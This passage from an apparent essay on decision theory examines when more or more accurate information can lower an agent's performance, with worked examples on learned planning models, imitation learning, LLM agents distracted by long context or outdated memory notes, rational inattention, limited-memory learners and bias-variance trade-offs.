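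The fourth experiment also asked how someone close to retirement could reduce the risk in his savings. Accuracy fell from 70.3% to 58.0% when people were given a text or diagram. The drop did not depend significantly on whether they had made retirement investments, how much they thought they knew, or how much they actually knew. The harm therefore seems to depend more consistently on whether the topic is familiar than on how much experience a person has with it. The weight, savings and diabetes questions also differed in other ways, so familiarity may not be the only cause.

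Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues found a similar result in *Causal information changes how we reason* (2025), which tested 337 people on four questions about health and money. Accuracy was 61.6% without extra information, 53.5% with a text and 50.1% with a diagram. Participants also explained their choices. With a diagram, people who said they relied only on the information provided tended to do better. With a text, people whose own beliefs partly matched it tended to do worse, while those whose beliefs did not match it at all tended to do better. This fits the idea that people judge worse when they mix their own beliefs with the information provided, although they were not assigned to these groups at random.

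The explanations also make it less clear which answers were mistakes. Some participants preferred exercise because they thought a healthy diet was too hard to keep up. Someone who chooses the walk for this reason may be judging what the student would really do, which is a slightly different question. A diagram that lists several causes could encourage such answers without making anyone's beliefs less accurate.

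Unlike the eldest sister, people who saw a diagram kept all their earlier knowledge, so losing a cue cannot explain their lower scores. If the researchers' answers are right, people must have misused the information, perhaps by treating each cause in the diagram as more important than it was. In the first experiment, the diagram raised the share who chose the weekend walk from 9.1% to 14.5%, and who chose to avoid friends from 0.9% to 4.4%. Exercise was one of the causes in the diagram, and socialising affected weight only indirectly.

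But the experiments don't show whether people held a wrong model, as the basketball fans did, or just struggled to pick out the relevant information. *Less is more* (2023), a follow-up on familiar choices such as buying a house, supports the second explanation. According to Kleinberg and colleagues' summary, people chose better with narrowly targeted causal information and worse when it came with extra material. Highlighting the relevant paths in a complex diagram worked about as well as removing everything else.

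## A planner whose learned model becomes more accurate

Many artificial agents plan by using a model to predict the result of each plan, then picking the plan with the best predicted result. Developers often train the model only to predict accurately, because it is hard to measure how much each prediction helps the agent choose. But a more accurate model can still lower the agent's payoff.

Suppose an agent has to choose one of four plans:

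| | True value | Model 1's estimate | Model 2's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Plan B | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| Plan C | 0 | −6 | 0 |
| Plan D | 0 | −6 | 10.5 |
| Average error | | 6 | 2.6 |
| Average squared error | | 36 | 27.6 |
| Plan the agent picks | | A | D |
| Payoff | | 10 | 0 |

Model 1 underestimates the value of every plan by 6, but this does no harm because the plans are still ranked correctly. Model 2 is exactly right about three of the four plans and does better than Model 1 on both averages. But its one error ranks a worthless plan first, so the agent's payoff falls from 10 to 0.

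Model 2 contains a new error, but an agent can also do worse by correcting an old one. Suppose an agent with Model 1 learns the exact value of plan B and nothing else. Its estimates are now 4, 9, −6 and −6, so it switches to B and gets 9 instead of 10. Like the patient and the investor, it has corrected only one of two offsetting errors.

### A guarantee based on the largest error

Accuracy does protect the agent if it holds for every plan. Write V(a) for the true value of plan a and M(a) for the model's estimate, and suppose no estimate is off by more than ε. Let a* be the best plan and â the plan the agent picks. Then

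V(â) ≥ M(â) − ε ≥ M(a*) − ε ≥ V(a*) − 2ε

The first and last steps use the limit on the error. The middle step holds because the agent picks the plan with the highest estimate. So the agent loses at most 2ε compared with the best plan.

No smaller limit would hold in general. If ε is 1, the model could rate a plan worth 10 at 9 and a plan worth 8.01 at 9.01. The agent would pick the second plan and lose 1.99.

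In the example, the largest error is 6 for Model 1 and 10.5 for Model 2, so Model 2 is less accurate by this measure. Reducing the largest error lowers the most the agent can lose, but the agent may still lose more than before. A third model might rate the four plans at 9, 9.5, 0 and 0. It is never off by more than 1, but the agent picks B and gets 9, less than it got with Model 1.

The exact loss depends on the model's estimates for just two plans. It equals the amount by which the model underrates the best plan, plus the amount by which it overrates the chosen plan, minus the chosen plan's lead over the best plan in the model's estimates. For Model 2 this is 0 + 10.5 − 0.5 = 10.

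A low average error gives no such guarantee, because the error on one plan can be large if the errors on the others are small. If there were 996 more worthless plans and Model 2 were exactly right about all of them, its average squared error would fall to 0.11, but the agent would still pick D and get nothing. In general, with n plans and an average squared error of e, the estimate for one plan can be off by as much as √(ne). An agent that picks the plan with the highest estimate is also more likely to pick one whose value the model overestimates.

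Similar guarantees hold for an agent that acts repeatedly, but they can be very weak. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, consider an agent that earns between 0 and 1 at each step and multiplies the weight of each later step by a discount factor γ. If it misjudges every step's reward by up to ε, it loses at most 2ε ÷ (1 − γ). With γ at 0.99, the most it could earn in total is 100, and an ε of 0.01 could cost it 2. Errors about what will happen next are more dangerous because they accumulate. If the agent's probabilities for the next observation are off by up to ε, the limit is

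2 ÷ (1 − γ) − 2 ÷ (1 − γ(1 − ε))

With the same numbers this is 99.5, so an error of one percentage point per step leaves the agent with almost no guarantee.

### A tourist with the wrong book

A thought experiment from an online forum gives a different reason not to rely on accuracy. A hungry tourist has a map of restaurants and sights. A villain replaces it with a thick book listing where every resident of the city lives. The book contains far more information about the city than the map, but it doesn't help the tourist find lunch.

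In the second half of the story, the larger body of information is worse for almost any goal. This answers the objection that the book would be better for other goals, so that more information helps on average. The villain locks the tourist in a room that kills anyone who enters the wrong password, and offers a library about the room's machinery in exchange for the book. The tourist accepts, but the password was in the book, and almost any goal requires getting out alive.

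In both halves, however, the tourist swaps one body of information for another. Like the eldest sister, the tourist is worse off because information is missing, so neither half contradicts Good's theorem. Commenters on the forum also objected that accuracy depends on which questions are on the test. The map would score higher than the book on a test made up of questions the tourist needs answered.

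The story still works as a warning about training. A developer who trains a model of limited size to predict everything equally well may end up with a model like the book when the agent needs one like the map. Another commenter gave an example in which adding information can hurt. Database software uses statistics about its data to estimate how much work each way of answering a query would take, and more detailed statistics occasionally lead it to choose a slower way. The software is then like the agent that learned the value of B but not of A.

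A planner may need only a small part of what a full model contains. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, consider an environment with n states and m possible actions in each. If every set of transition probabilities is equally likely at the start, learning which policy (a rule that assigns an action to each state) is best for a given reward reveals exactly n log₂ m bits about the environment. With 10 states and two actions, that is 10 bits, or one yes-or-no choice per state. A full model of the same environment has to specify 180 independent probabilities. Many of them could be wrong, and the model could still lead the planner to the best action in every state.

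### Planning further ahead with a poor model

An agent with a poor model can sometimes do better by planning less far ahead. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) tested this in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, using 1,000 randomly generated problems with 10 states and two actions. The true discount factor was 0.99, equivalent to looking about 100 steps ahead. The agent estimated its model from 5 to 50 short records of random behaviour and then planned as if the model were correct.

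On average, the agent did best when it planned with a discount factor well below 0.99, the true value that the researchers used to score it. The best discount factor for planning rose as the agent got more data.

Jiang and colleagues explain this by counting the policies that could look best under a wrong model. With a discount factor of 0, the agent takes the highest immediate reward in each state, so if it knows the rewards and there are no ties, it will choose the same policy whatever its model predicts about the future. With a factor close enough to 1, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies could be best under some model, so errors in the model can change the agent's choice in more ways.

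They also prove an upper limit on the agent's loss, with one part that shrinks as the agent looks further ahead and another that grows. The limit is too loose to show which horizon to use. If the true discount factor is 0.99 and the agent plans with 0.6, the first part alone allows a loss of 97.5 times the largest reward per step, when the most the agent could earn is 100 times that reward. The experiments are better evidence than the formula. In them, choosing the discount factor by testing plans on held-out data worked nearly as well as using the best fixed factor for each amount of data.

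An agent that looks further ahead draws more conclusions from the same model without gaining new observations. These conclusions get worse if the model's errors accumulate. With perfect forecasts, extra look-ahead is merely redundant, as *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling* (2026) illustrates for batteries that trade electricity.

The problem remains with recent learned models. *HaM-World* (2026) reports that the best horizon for one such model was between 6 and 14 steps on four control tasks. At 20 steps, performance on three of the tasks was 8.8% to 85.8% lower than at the usual setting of 6. The best horizon can also vary within a task, and *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) describes a planner that plans fewer steps ahead in states where its model is less accurate.

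### Imitators that see more

Extra observations can also harm an agent that learns to act by copying an expert. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two systems that learn to drive from recordings of a human driver. One sees only the road, and the other also sees the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The system that sees the dashboard learns to brake when the light is on, which fits the recordings very well. It drives badly on the road because the light is an effect of braking, not a reason for it.

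Suppose the driver brakes for 20 consecutive video frames out of every 200. A system that repeats its previous action matches the driver in 198 of the 200 frames, missing only the start and end of the braking. Another system brakes when it detects pedestrians and gets one frame in 20 wrong, so it matches the driver in 190. The first system is more accurate, but if it sets off without braking, it will never brake. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem.

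De Haan and colleagues produced the same effect in several control tasks and video games by adding the expert's previous action to a system's input. In Pong, the system with this extra input predicted the expert's moves better on new recordings but scored lower when it played. They also cite other researchers' driving experiment in a realistic video game. A system given the car's recent path had a prediction error of 0.834, compared with 0.989 for one without it, but it drove about half as far and averaged 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4.

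The system that sees the dashboard has more informative observations in Blackwell's sense, but it does worse because it learned a rule that holds only while the expert is driving. Once the system drives, its own actions determine what the light does, much as the manager's effort determined the results he saw. De Haan and colleagues reduced the problem by letting the system try different rules or ask the expert about selected situations, which helped it separate causes from effects.

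### Language models with more to read

An agent built on a language model reads its instructions, notes and search results as one text, called its context, before it acts. More context can distract the agent, making the right information harder to find or use, or it can lead the agent to believe something false and act on it. The second problem is closer to the earlier cases of misspecified models. Language models' outputs rarely include their probabilities, so experimenters have to infer from an agent's choices which problem occurred.

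*The First Drop of Ink* (2026) measures distraction by varying the length of the context and its share of "hard" distractors, passages that are difficult to tell apart from useful ones. The table shows how often the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered factual questions correctly when the rest of the context was easy to dismiss. Lengths are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Hard distractors | 4,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
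|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 88.0% | 87.0% |
| 5% | 90.0% | 85.0% | 76.0% |
| 10% | 89.5% | 80.0% | 72.5% |
| All | 82.5% | 73.5% | 62.0% |

With only easy distractors, the longest context lowered the model's score by 2 points. At that length, making a tenth of the distractors hard lowered the score by another 14.5 points, and making the rest hard lowered it by 10.5 more.

A longer context can hurt a model's performance even when nothing in it is misleading. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), researchers replaced the irrelevant text with blank space, and most models still did worse as the context got longer. Blank space contains no false information, so the decline must come from a limit on how well the models process long contexts.

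Some apparent distraction may be ambiguity. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) tested whether a model could find a number in a text. Up to 100 distractors with a different label, such as "backup code", did not reduce its accuracy, but twenty sentences identical to the right one except for the number reduced it to zero. If nothing else marked the right sentence, however, even a perfect reader would have had to guess.

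### Acting on an outdated note

Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, come closer to isolating the case where an agent acts on a false belief. They gave simple tasks, such as booking a meeting room, to Qwen3 language models of four sizes. The prompt always contained the current, correct room, and with only that information every model chose correctly at least 98% of the time. They then added an outdated note that named a different room.

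The largest model, with 8 billion parameters, always ignored a plain outdated note. When the researchers made the note more plausible, partly by dating it later than the current record, the same model followed it every time, and its accuracy fell from 100% to zero. The smallest model followed the most plausible note only 63% of the time. The larger models read the dates correctly, which seems to have made them easier to mislead. When the researchers resolved the conflict before giving the models the text, all four were almost always right.

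A later date is normally a good reason to trust a note, but the models went wrong here because the date was false. The result shows what happens when an agent depends on a cue that is no longer reliable. It comes from small models and from prompts that the researchers designed to mislead.

Notes that an agent keeps for itself can also go out of date. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), outdated entries caused the only statistically significant harm to agents that used tools. Irrelevant and contradictory entries had small effects that could have been due to chance. The agent also ignored the correct value in 25 of the 55 test episodes where the memory system had supplied it.

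On average, though, memory can help. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, tested an agent with five kinds of memory, all of which stored lessons from earlier tasks. Without memory its average score was 79.5, and with memory it was between 80.3 and 90.2. But the agent also failed some tasks that it had solved three times out of three without memory. The researchers asked another language model to judge the causes of 355 such failures:

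| Cause | Failures |
|---|---|
| The lesson was wrong | 70 |
| The lesson was right but did not apply to this task | 41 |
| The agent misused a valid lesson | 45 |
| The agent missed a better lesson | 28 |
| No link to any lesson | 171 |

About half of the failures therefore had no visible connection to memory. The agent's results vary from run to run, and when the researchers ran it again without memory, it failed 9.7% of the tasks it had usually solved before. Without this comparison, a count of new failures would exaggerate the harm from memory. The rate was only 4.5% with the best system, which let the agent check each lesson against the record it came from.

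### Accurate information that agents use badly

Programmers often give coding agents a file that describes a project and its rules. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 438 programming tasks, with and without such files. Files written by a language model lowered the success rate by 0.5 percentage points on one set of tasks and 2 on the other, while files written by the project's developers raised it by 2.4 points. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the model-written files raised costs by 20% or more because agents followed the instructions and searched and tested more. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026), a smaller study of 17 tasks, also found no measurable change in success, but could not rule out effects below 10 to 15 points. These files don't seem worth their cost, but there is little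 sign that they mislead the agents.

The experiment closest to the four plans is in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026). Nine models that process both text and images could try out actions in a simulator before acting in the real environment. The tasks included puzzles, navigation and moving objects with a robot arm. The simulator made no errors, so an agent that used it well should have performed better.

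Average success fell by 4 to 8 percentage points for six of the models and stayed the same for one. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 improved, the first from 41% to 43% and the second from 47% to 48%. The effect on a single task could differ sharply between models. In a game about crossing a frozen lake without falling in, GPT-5 rose from 77% to 89%, while Qwen2.5-VL-72B fell from 61% to 45%. When the researchers required agents to simulate before acting, performance fell further.

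Many of the failures came from agents that kept replanning without making progress or misread the simulator's output. Other agents used the simulator to confirm a single wrong guess instead of comparing several. Agents that called the simulator more often succeeded less, but the extra calls may not have caused the failures, since a stuck agent is likely to make more calls.

In the procedure that Qian and colleagues describe, each simulated action also uses up one of a limited number of turns, so an agent that runs many simulations has fewer turns left to act. Some of the loss may therefore come from having fewer turns rather than from using the information badly, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

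## An agent with limited attention, memory or data

If each simulation uses up one of an agent's turns, the agent has a reason to run fewer simulations, even if the simulator never errs and the agent never misreads it. Many agents have similar limits. They lack the attention to study all the available information, the memory to keep it, the time to compute with it, or the data to learn what it means. In theories of such bounded agents, an agent can also do best with less than all the available information. But in most of these theories, it has no reason to turn down information that takes none of its limited resources to use.

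### Paying for attention

The economic theory of rational inattention treats attention as scarce. Its agent has the right model and can learn as much as it likes about the state before choosing, but it loses utility in proportion to the uncertainty it removes. Most economists follow Christopher Sims, who proposed the theory, and measure this reduction in uncertainty with mutual information, the quantity that gave the value of a signal to Kelly's gambler. According to *Attention elasticities and invariant information costs* (2021), they do so largely because mutual information is easy to work with, so the theory's exact numbers deserve less trust than its general conclusions.

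Suppose an agent wins a prize of 1 for guessing which of two equally likely states is true. If it learns enough to be right with probability q, its remaining uncertainty, or entropy, is

H(q) = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q)

This is measured in nats, the natural-logarithm unit of information. It starts at ln 2, or 0.693 nats, and falls to zero when the agent is certain. If information costs 0.5 per nat, the agent's net payoff is

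q − 0.5 × [0.693 − H(q)]

Raising q by a small amount always adds that same amount to the expected prize. The cost per unit of increase is 0.5 × ln[q ÷ (1 − q)], which is zero at q = 0.5 and grows without limit as the agent nears certainty. The gain equals the cost when the odds of being right are e² to 1 (about 7.4 to 1), or an accuracy of 88%.

| Accuracy | Information, in nats | Cost | Net payoff |
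|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 70% | 0.082 | 0.041 | 0.659 |
| 80% | 0.193 | 0.096 | 0.704 |
| 88% | 0.328 | 0.164 | 0.717 |
| 95% | 0.495 | 0.247 | 0.703 |
| 100% | 0.693 | 0.347 | 0.653 |

The agent does best with a little under half the information it would need to be certain. At this price, its net payoff is 0.063 below the best if it learns everything and 0.217 below if it learns nothing. At a price of 1 per nat, learning nothing is better than learning everything, with a net payoff of 0.5 rather than 0.307. The agent then does best at 73% accuracy, for a net payoff of 0.620.

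*Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (2017) gives the general solution. The agent picks each option with a probability proportional to p × e^(v/λ), where v is the option's payoff, λ is the payoff the agent gives up per nat of information, and p is how often the agent picks that option overall. For some options p can be zero, so the agent never considers them. In the guessing problem this happens if one state is likely enough from the start. An agent that gives up 0.5 per nat stops learning once it is 88% sure, so if it starts out 90% sure of one state, it gathers no information and guesses that state every time.

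Free information never hurts this agent, because its model is right. Suppose it gets a free report that is right 70% of the time. It still gathers enough further information to become 88% sure, but it avoids the 0.041 deduction for learning the report's contents itself, so its net payoff rises from 0.717 to 0.758. *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) notes that the agent can make the fully informed choice when all information is free. Here, it would then get the whole prize.

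Even a free report may take attention to read. If the agent had to study the complete answer, with the usual 0.5 deducted per nat, it would get 0.653 instead of 0.717. It would do better to leave part of the answer unread, but it loses nothing by having the whole answer available.

### A learner with a small memory

Savage thought it obvious that free observations could not hurt, but he also thought his theory of decision applied only to "small worlds", in which a person can list the possibilities and give them probabilities. Leung (2020) borrows the term in *Learning in a Small/Big World* but defines it by the size of the problem relative to the learner's memory.

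Leung's learner tries to find out which of N possible states is true. Its only record of the past is its memory, which can be in any of M conditions. In each period it makes the guess attached to its current memory condition, receives a signal, and then stays in that condition or moves to another. It never finds out whether its guesses were right. Before it starts, it commits to the rules for guessing and moving that give the highest long-run average payoff. A Bayesian with unlimited memory would eventually learn the true state for certain. Leung's learner comes close to this if N ÷ M is small, and makes more mistakes as the ratio grows.

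Suppose there are only two states, and each signal points to the true one two times in three. A learner whose memory has only two possible conditions can do no better than remember the latest signal, which makes it right 67% of the time. With four conditions, it can also record whether it is sure of its guess. It becomes sure when a signal confirms the guess, but rarely responds when a signal contradicts it. The less often it responds, the closer its accuracy gets to 8/9, or 89%. Each extra condition can double its odds of being right. A learner with so little memory therefore does better by ignoring most of the evidence against its current guess.

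Suppose there are four equally likely states and still four memory conditions. The signal for the true state arrives with probability 2/5, and each of the other three signals with probability 1/5. A learner that gives each state one condition and treats all states alike again remembers only the latest signal, so it is right 40% of the time.

A later version of the paper, Leung (2024), compares this with a learner that never guesses two of the states and disregards every signal that points to them. That leaves two states, four memory conditions, and signals that are twice as likely to be right as wrong. The learner is right 89% of the time if the truth is one of the two remaining states, and always wrong otherwise. Overall, it is right 44% of the time, which beats 40%, even though all four states were equally likely and it had no special reason to drop those two.

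Ignoring half the states helps only while the signals are weak. In this example, it stops helping once the signal for the true state is about 2.7 times as likely as each other signal. If it is four times as likely, a learner that considers all four states is right 57% of the time, and one that ignores two is right 49%. Leung proves that for any given problem, a learner with enough memory should not ignore any state. With a small memory, the best states to ignore are those that are improbable, matter little to the payoff, or are hard to tell apart from another state.

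Some of the wrong models in earlier cases may therefore be sensible ways to save memory. A manager who never considers that his own ability is low can use all his memory to learn about his teammate, and someone who never considers that reports might be copies can concentrate on what the reports are about. Leung points out that Enke and Zimmermann's subjects stopped double counting when the task became simple enough, as the theory predicts. But the theory shows only that an efficient learner could behave like this, not that overconfident managers or people who count reports twice have chosen well what to ignore.

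Differences in memory alone can make people disagree permanently. Suppose state 1 has a probability of 36% and states 2 and 3 have 32% each. Signal *a* arrives 50% of the time in state 1, 80% in state 2 and 20% in state 3, and signal *b* arrives the rest of the time. A learner with one memory condition always guesses state 1 and is right 36% of the time. A learner with two conditions does best by ignoring state 1. It guesses state 2 after *a* and state 3 after *b*, and is right about 51% of the time (0.64 × 0.8). The two learners start with the same beliefs and see the same endless series of signals, but they never make the same guess.

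### Judging the program

Leung's learner makes a wrong choice in every period when the truth is one of the states it ignores, yet there may be no available set of rules that does better on average. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, argue that the right way to judge any agent with limited computing power is to compare it with the alternatives available to it in this way. A perfectly rational agent takes the best action at every moment, given what it has observed. But working out the best action takes time, so no real machine can always take it in most environments. A chess program that searched every line to the end would find the best move, but might take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

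Good, whose theorem began this subject, suggested in 1971 that agents should maximise expected payoff after subtracting the cost of thinking. Russell and Subramanian object that choosing the ideal amount of thought for each decision can be harder than the decision itself. They judge the whole program instead. An agent is *bounded optimal* if no other program that its machine can run would earn a higher expected payoff in the environments it may face:

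best program = argmax over programs l that machine M can run of V(l, M, E)

Here V is the expected payoff from running program l on machine M in the set of environments E. If M can hold only finitely many programs, at least one of them meets this standard.

We can work out the best program for some simple cases. Suppose a machine that sorts letters can use any of three procedures to read an address. The first takes 2 seconds and produces a decision worth 0.2, the second takes 5 seconds and produces one worth 0.5, and the third takes 7 seconds and produces one worth 0.7. If the next letter arrives after exactly 6 seconds, the machine should use the 5-second procedure. If each second spent reading instead reduces the decision's value by a fixed amount, the machine should use the procedure with the highest value after that reduction.

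If the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any time up to 10 seconds, the 7-second procedure has only a 30% chance of finishing in time, so its expected value is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The 5-second procedure has an expected value of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The slower procedure makes better use of the image of the address, but the machine does better on average with the faster one, despite its worse reading. Time pressure therefore gives the machine a reason to leave some information in the image unused, as the penalty for attention did for the guessing agent.

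### A true predictor and too little data

Attention and computing time limit how much information an agent can take in. An agent with plenty of both can still have too little data to learn what a piece of information means.

Suppose a forecaster predicts a quantity y from a predictor x, which is equally often 1 and −1. The truth is

y = bx + noise

where b is the size of the effect and the noise has an average of zero and a variance of σ². The forecaster knows this form but not the value of b. If it ignores x and always predicts zero, its expected squared error is σ² + b². If it estimates b from n past observations by least squares, which here means averaging x times y, its estimate is right on average but has a variance of σ²/n. Its expected squared error is then σ² + σ²/n. Using x therefore helps only if

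b² > σ²/n

For b = 0.2 and σ = 1, n must exceed 25. With less data, the forecaster predicts better by ignoring a predictor that really does affect the outcome. (If x takes other values at random, the threshold changes slightly.)

Statisticians call this a trade-off between bias and variance. Leaving x out causes a bias, because the forecasts are wrong in the same way every time x takes the same value. Estimating its effect adds variance, because the estimate depends on the accidents of a particular sample. The table shows how much each method adds to the noise variance of 1, which no forecaster can avoid:

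| Observations | Ignoring the predictor | Least-squares estimate | Estimate shrunk toward zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.040 | 0.200 | 0.033 |
| 10 | 0.040 | 0.100 | 0.029 |
| 25 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.020 |
| 100 | 0.040 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

In the last column, the forecaster multiplies its least-squares estimate by b² ÷ (b² + σ²/n). This beats both other methods at every sample size. A forecaster that uses Bayes's rule multiplies by the same factor if it knows that effects like this one average zero, follow a normal distribution, and typically have a size of 0.2. On average, the predictor never hurts such a forecaster, however little data it has.

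Least squares gives the same answer as Bayes's rule with a prior that treats every effect size as equally likely, so an effect of 1,000 is as plausible as one of 0.2. If effects are in fact small, that prior is badly wrong, and the forecaster mistakes noise for a large effect. The harm from a weak predictor is therefore another case of an agent overreacting because its model is wrong.

The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton argued in 2009 that this trade-off explains why simple rules can predict better than complex ones. One such rule, take-the-best, compares two cities by the most reliable cue that distinguishes them and ignores the rest. Unlike the recognition heuristic, it can help someone who has heard of every city.

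Ignoring some predictors can make a forecast more accurate. Suppose a forecaster has one strong predictor with an effect of 1 and ten weak ones with effects of 0.2, all unrelated to one another. With 20 observations, estimating all eleven effects by least squares adds 11/20 = 0.55 to the squared error. A simple rule that uses only the strong predictor adds 1/20 + 10 × 0.04 = 0.45. With 50 observations, the figures are 0.22 and 0.42, so the simple rule is much worse. Such a rule has an advantage only while data are scarce, and only if the predictors it ignores are weak. Jiang and colleagues' planner similarly did better by looking less far ahead until it had enough data for a reliable model.

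### Knowing how the data fit together

A forecaster that knows the typical size of an effect learns more from the same data. Davies and Sankar (2026), in *The value of conceptual knowledge*, calculate what such background knowledge is worth. In their main example, a farmer wants to estimate how two fertilisers affect his crops. He may know that both work mainly by supplying nitrogen, so if one is effective, the other probably is too. He can run one trial, using more or less of each fertiliser than usual.

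Suppose the two effects each have a variance of 1, their correlation is 0.8, and a trial's result includes noise with a variance of 1. The farmer's loss is the average squared error of his two estimates, which is 1 if he runs no trial. A farmer who knows about nitrogen should use more of both fertilisers together, because this tests the component they share. This lowers his loss by 0.579.

A farmer who doesn't know about nitrogen assumes the two effects are unrelated. He expects any trial of the same overall size to lower his loss by 0.25, so he has no reason to prefer one to another. The actual reduction depends on which he happens to choose:

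| Trial | Reduction he expects | Actual reduction | Reduction if he knew about nitrogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| More of both fertilisers | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.579 |
| More of one only | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| More of one and less of the other | 0.25 | −0.05 | 0.017 |

Davies and Sankar put the value of the farmer's missing knowledge at 0.579 − 0.25 = 0.329, and 0.25 is also what he would actually gain on average from a trial chosen at random. But the bottom row shows that a trial can leave him worse off. That trial measures the difference between the two effects, which is usually small. He thinks large differences are common, so he gives the noisy result too much weight. A farmer who knows about nitrogen gives the same result little weight and gains slightly from it.

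The value of conceptual knowledge rises at first as the farmer gets more data, then falls toward zero. With a noise variance of 10, knowing about nitrogen is worth about 0.15 with two trials, 0.25 with ten and 0.04 with a hundred. When trials are few, the farmer gains from each one he aims well, but with very many he could have tested everything and found the connection in the results. At this level of noise, a farmer who knows about nitrogen should spend his first 44 trials on the shared component and learn nothing about the difference, which is too small to be worth a trial until then.

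Davies and Sankar assume that a correct model exists and that the farmer can know it, so they don't consider what happens if someone teaches him a false concept. In a related experiment in Uganda, Sankar and colleagues found that farmers who received both concepts and data made more profitable decisions than those who received data alone.

### Ignoring a signal with no limits at all

Even an agent with unlimited attention, memory, computing power and data can have a reason to ignore a signal that predicts what it cares about. *Compressed Environments* (Berg and Hoffrage, 2010) gives the example of a small community that depends on a boat and decides each week how much effort to spend guarding it against theft. Theft is more likely if rivals have recently attacked, but an attack also kills some of the people who operate the boat, which makes the boat less valuable.

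Let f be the probability of theft if nobody guards the boat, v the value of the boat, and a the effort, from 0 to 1. Effort reduces the probability of theft to f(1 − a) and costs ca²/2. The best effort is then

a = fv ÷ c

Suppose c is 10. In a peaceful week, f is 0.2 and v is 10, and after an attack, f is 0.4 and v is 5. The best effort is 0.2 in both cases, because an attack doubles the risk of theft but halves the loss from it. The community can therefore ignore attacks when it decides how carefully to guard the boat.

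Such exact cancellation must be rare. If the boat were still worth 8 after an attack, the best effort would rise from 0.2 to 0.32. But if attacks happened in half of all weeks, a community that ignored them and kept its effort at 0.26 would lose only 0.018 per week compared with one that adjusted. Berg and Hoffrage add that people can ignore more signals if they can adjust their effort only in coarse steps, or if full effort is so easy that it is always worthwhile. For example, a driver who always wears a seat belt doesn't need to know the day's accident risk.

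Berg and Hoffrage's result is consistent with Good's theorem, because news of an attack does the community no harm. The news has no value, like a weather forecast too weak to change the bettor's decision. Berg and Hoffrage nevertheless present the result as a challenge to the view that rational agents should use all relevant information.

### Refusing information and declining to pay for it

Under rational inattention, an agent has a reason not to acquire information when the resources needed to get it outweigh its benefit. Similarly, Berg and Hoffrage's community should not give up anything for news that would leave its effort unchanged. But neither has a reason to refuse the information if it is free.

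Leung's learner and Russell and Subramanian's machine have no such reason either, provided that their designer chooses their rules with the new information in mind. The designer can pick rules that discard a free signal, so the best rules with the signal are at least as good as the best rules without it. This is Savage's argument, except that the designer, rather than the agent, is free to ignore the signal. It also requires that discarding the signal take no time or memory.

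Extra information can hurt a learner whose rules are already fixed. Suppose a learner with two memory states always believes the latest report, and its only source is right 80% of the time. If a second source that is right 60% of the time starts to report just after the first in every period, the learner will always guess from the second report, and its accuracy will fall from 80% to 60%. With new rules it could ignore the second source, but until it has them, it would do better to refuse the extra reports.

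Limited data can be a similar reason to refuse information. A forecaster that has only ten observations and must estimate every effect by least squares should turn down a free predictor with an effect of 0.2, because using it raises the expected squared error from 1.04 to 1.10. If the forecaster can shrink its estimate by the right amount, the predictor lowers the error to 1.029, so it should accept. The farmer who doesn't know about nitrogen should refuse the result of a trial that compares the two fertilisers, although he expects to gain 0.25 from it. Once he learns about nitrogen, he should accept the result if it is free, but pay no more than 0.017 for it.

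## An agent that doubts its own reasoning

Given his beliefs, the farmer has no reason to refuse the result of the trial that compares the two fertilisers. The same was true of the bettor who trusted the weather, the naive patient and the overconfident manager when they were offered information. Each was certain that his model was right and that he would use new information according to it. An agent like this never assigns a negative value to free information.

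Neth argues that an agent can have good reason to refuse free information if it is unsure that it will update by Bayes's rule. Good's theorem assumes that the choice an agent expects to make after a signal is the best one by its present probabilities. This requires the agent to be certain that it will update by Bayes's rule, and it isn't enough that it will in fact do so. The agents in Neth's examples don't need to make a mistake, because doubt alone can make refusal the right choice.

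### A forecast read backwards

In the horse race, an accurate forecast raised the bettor's expected payoff from 0 to 0.25. Suppose he thinks there is a probability ε that he will get the forecast backwards, and bet on B in rain and on A in sunshine. Such a bet wins only one time in four, so its expected payoff is 1/4 × 1 − 3/4 × 2 = −1.25. By his present probabilities, the forecast is worth

0.25(1 − ε) − 1.25ε = 0.25 − 1.5ε

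This is negative when ε is above 1/6. If he thinks he has a 10% chance of getting the forecast backwards, the forecast is worth 0.10 and he should listen to it. At 20%, it is worth −0.05 and he should refuse it.

The forecast can harm him only if he forgets his doubt when he hears it. If he still allowed for a mistake at that point, he would put the chance of the horse he favours at

0.75(1 − ε) + 0.25ε = 0.75 − 0.5ε

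When ε is above 1/6, this falls below 2/3, the level at which a bet is worth making, so he would not bet and would lose nothing. This bettor expects to feel sure of himself at the wrong moment, unlike the sophisticated patient, who always allows for his misreadings.

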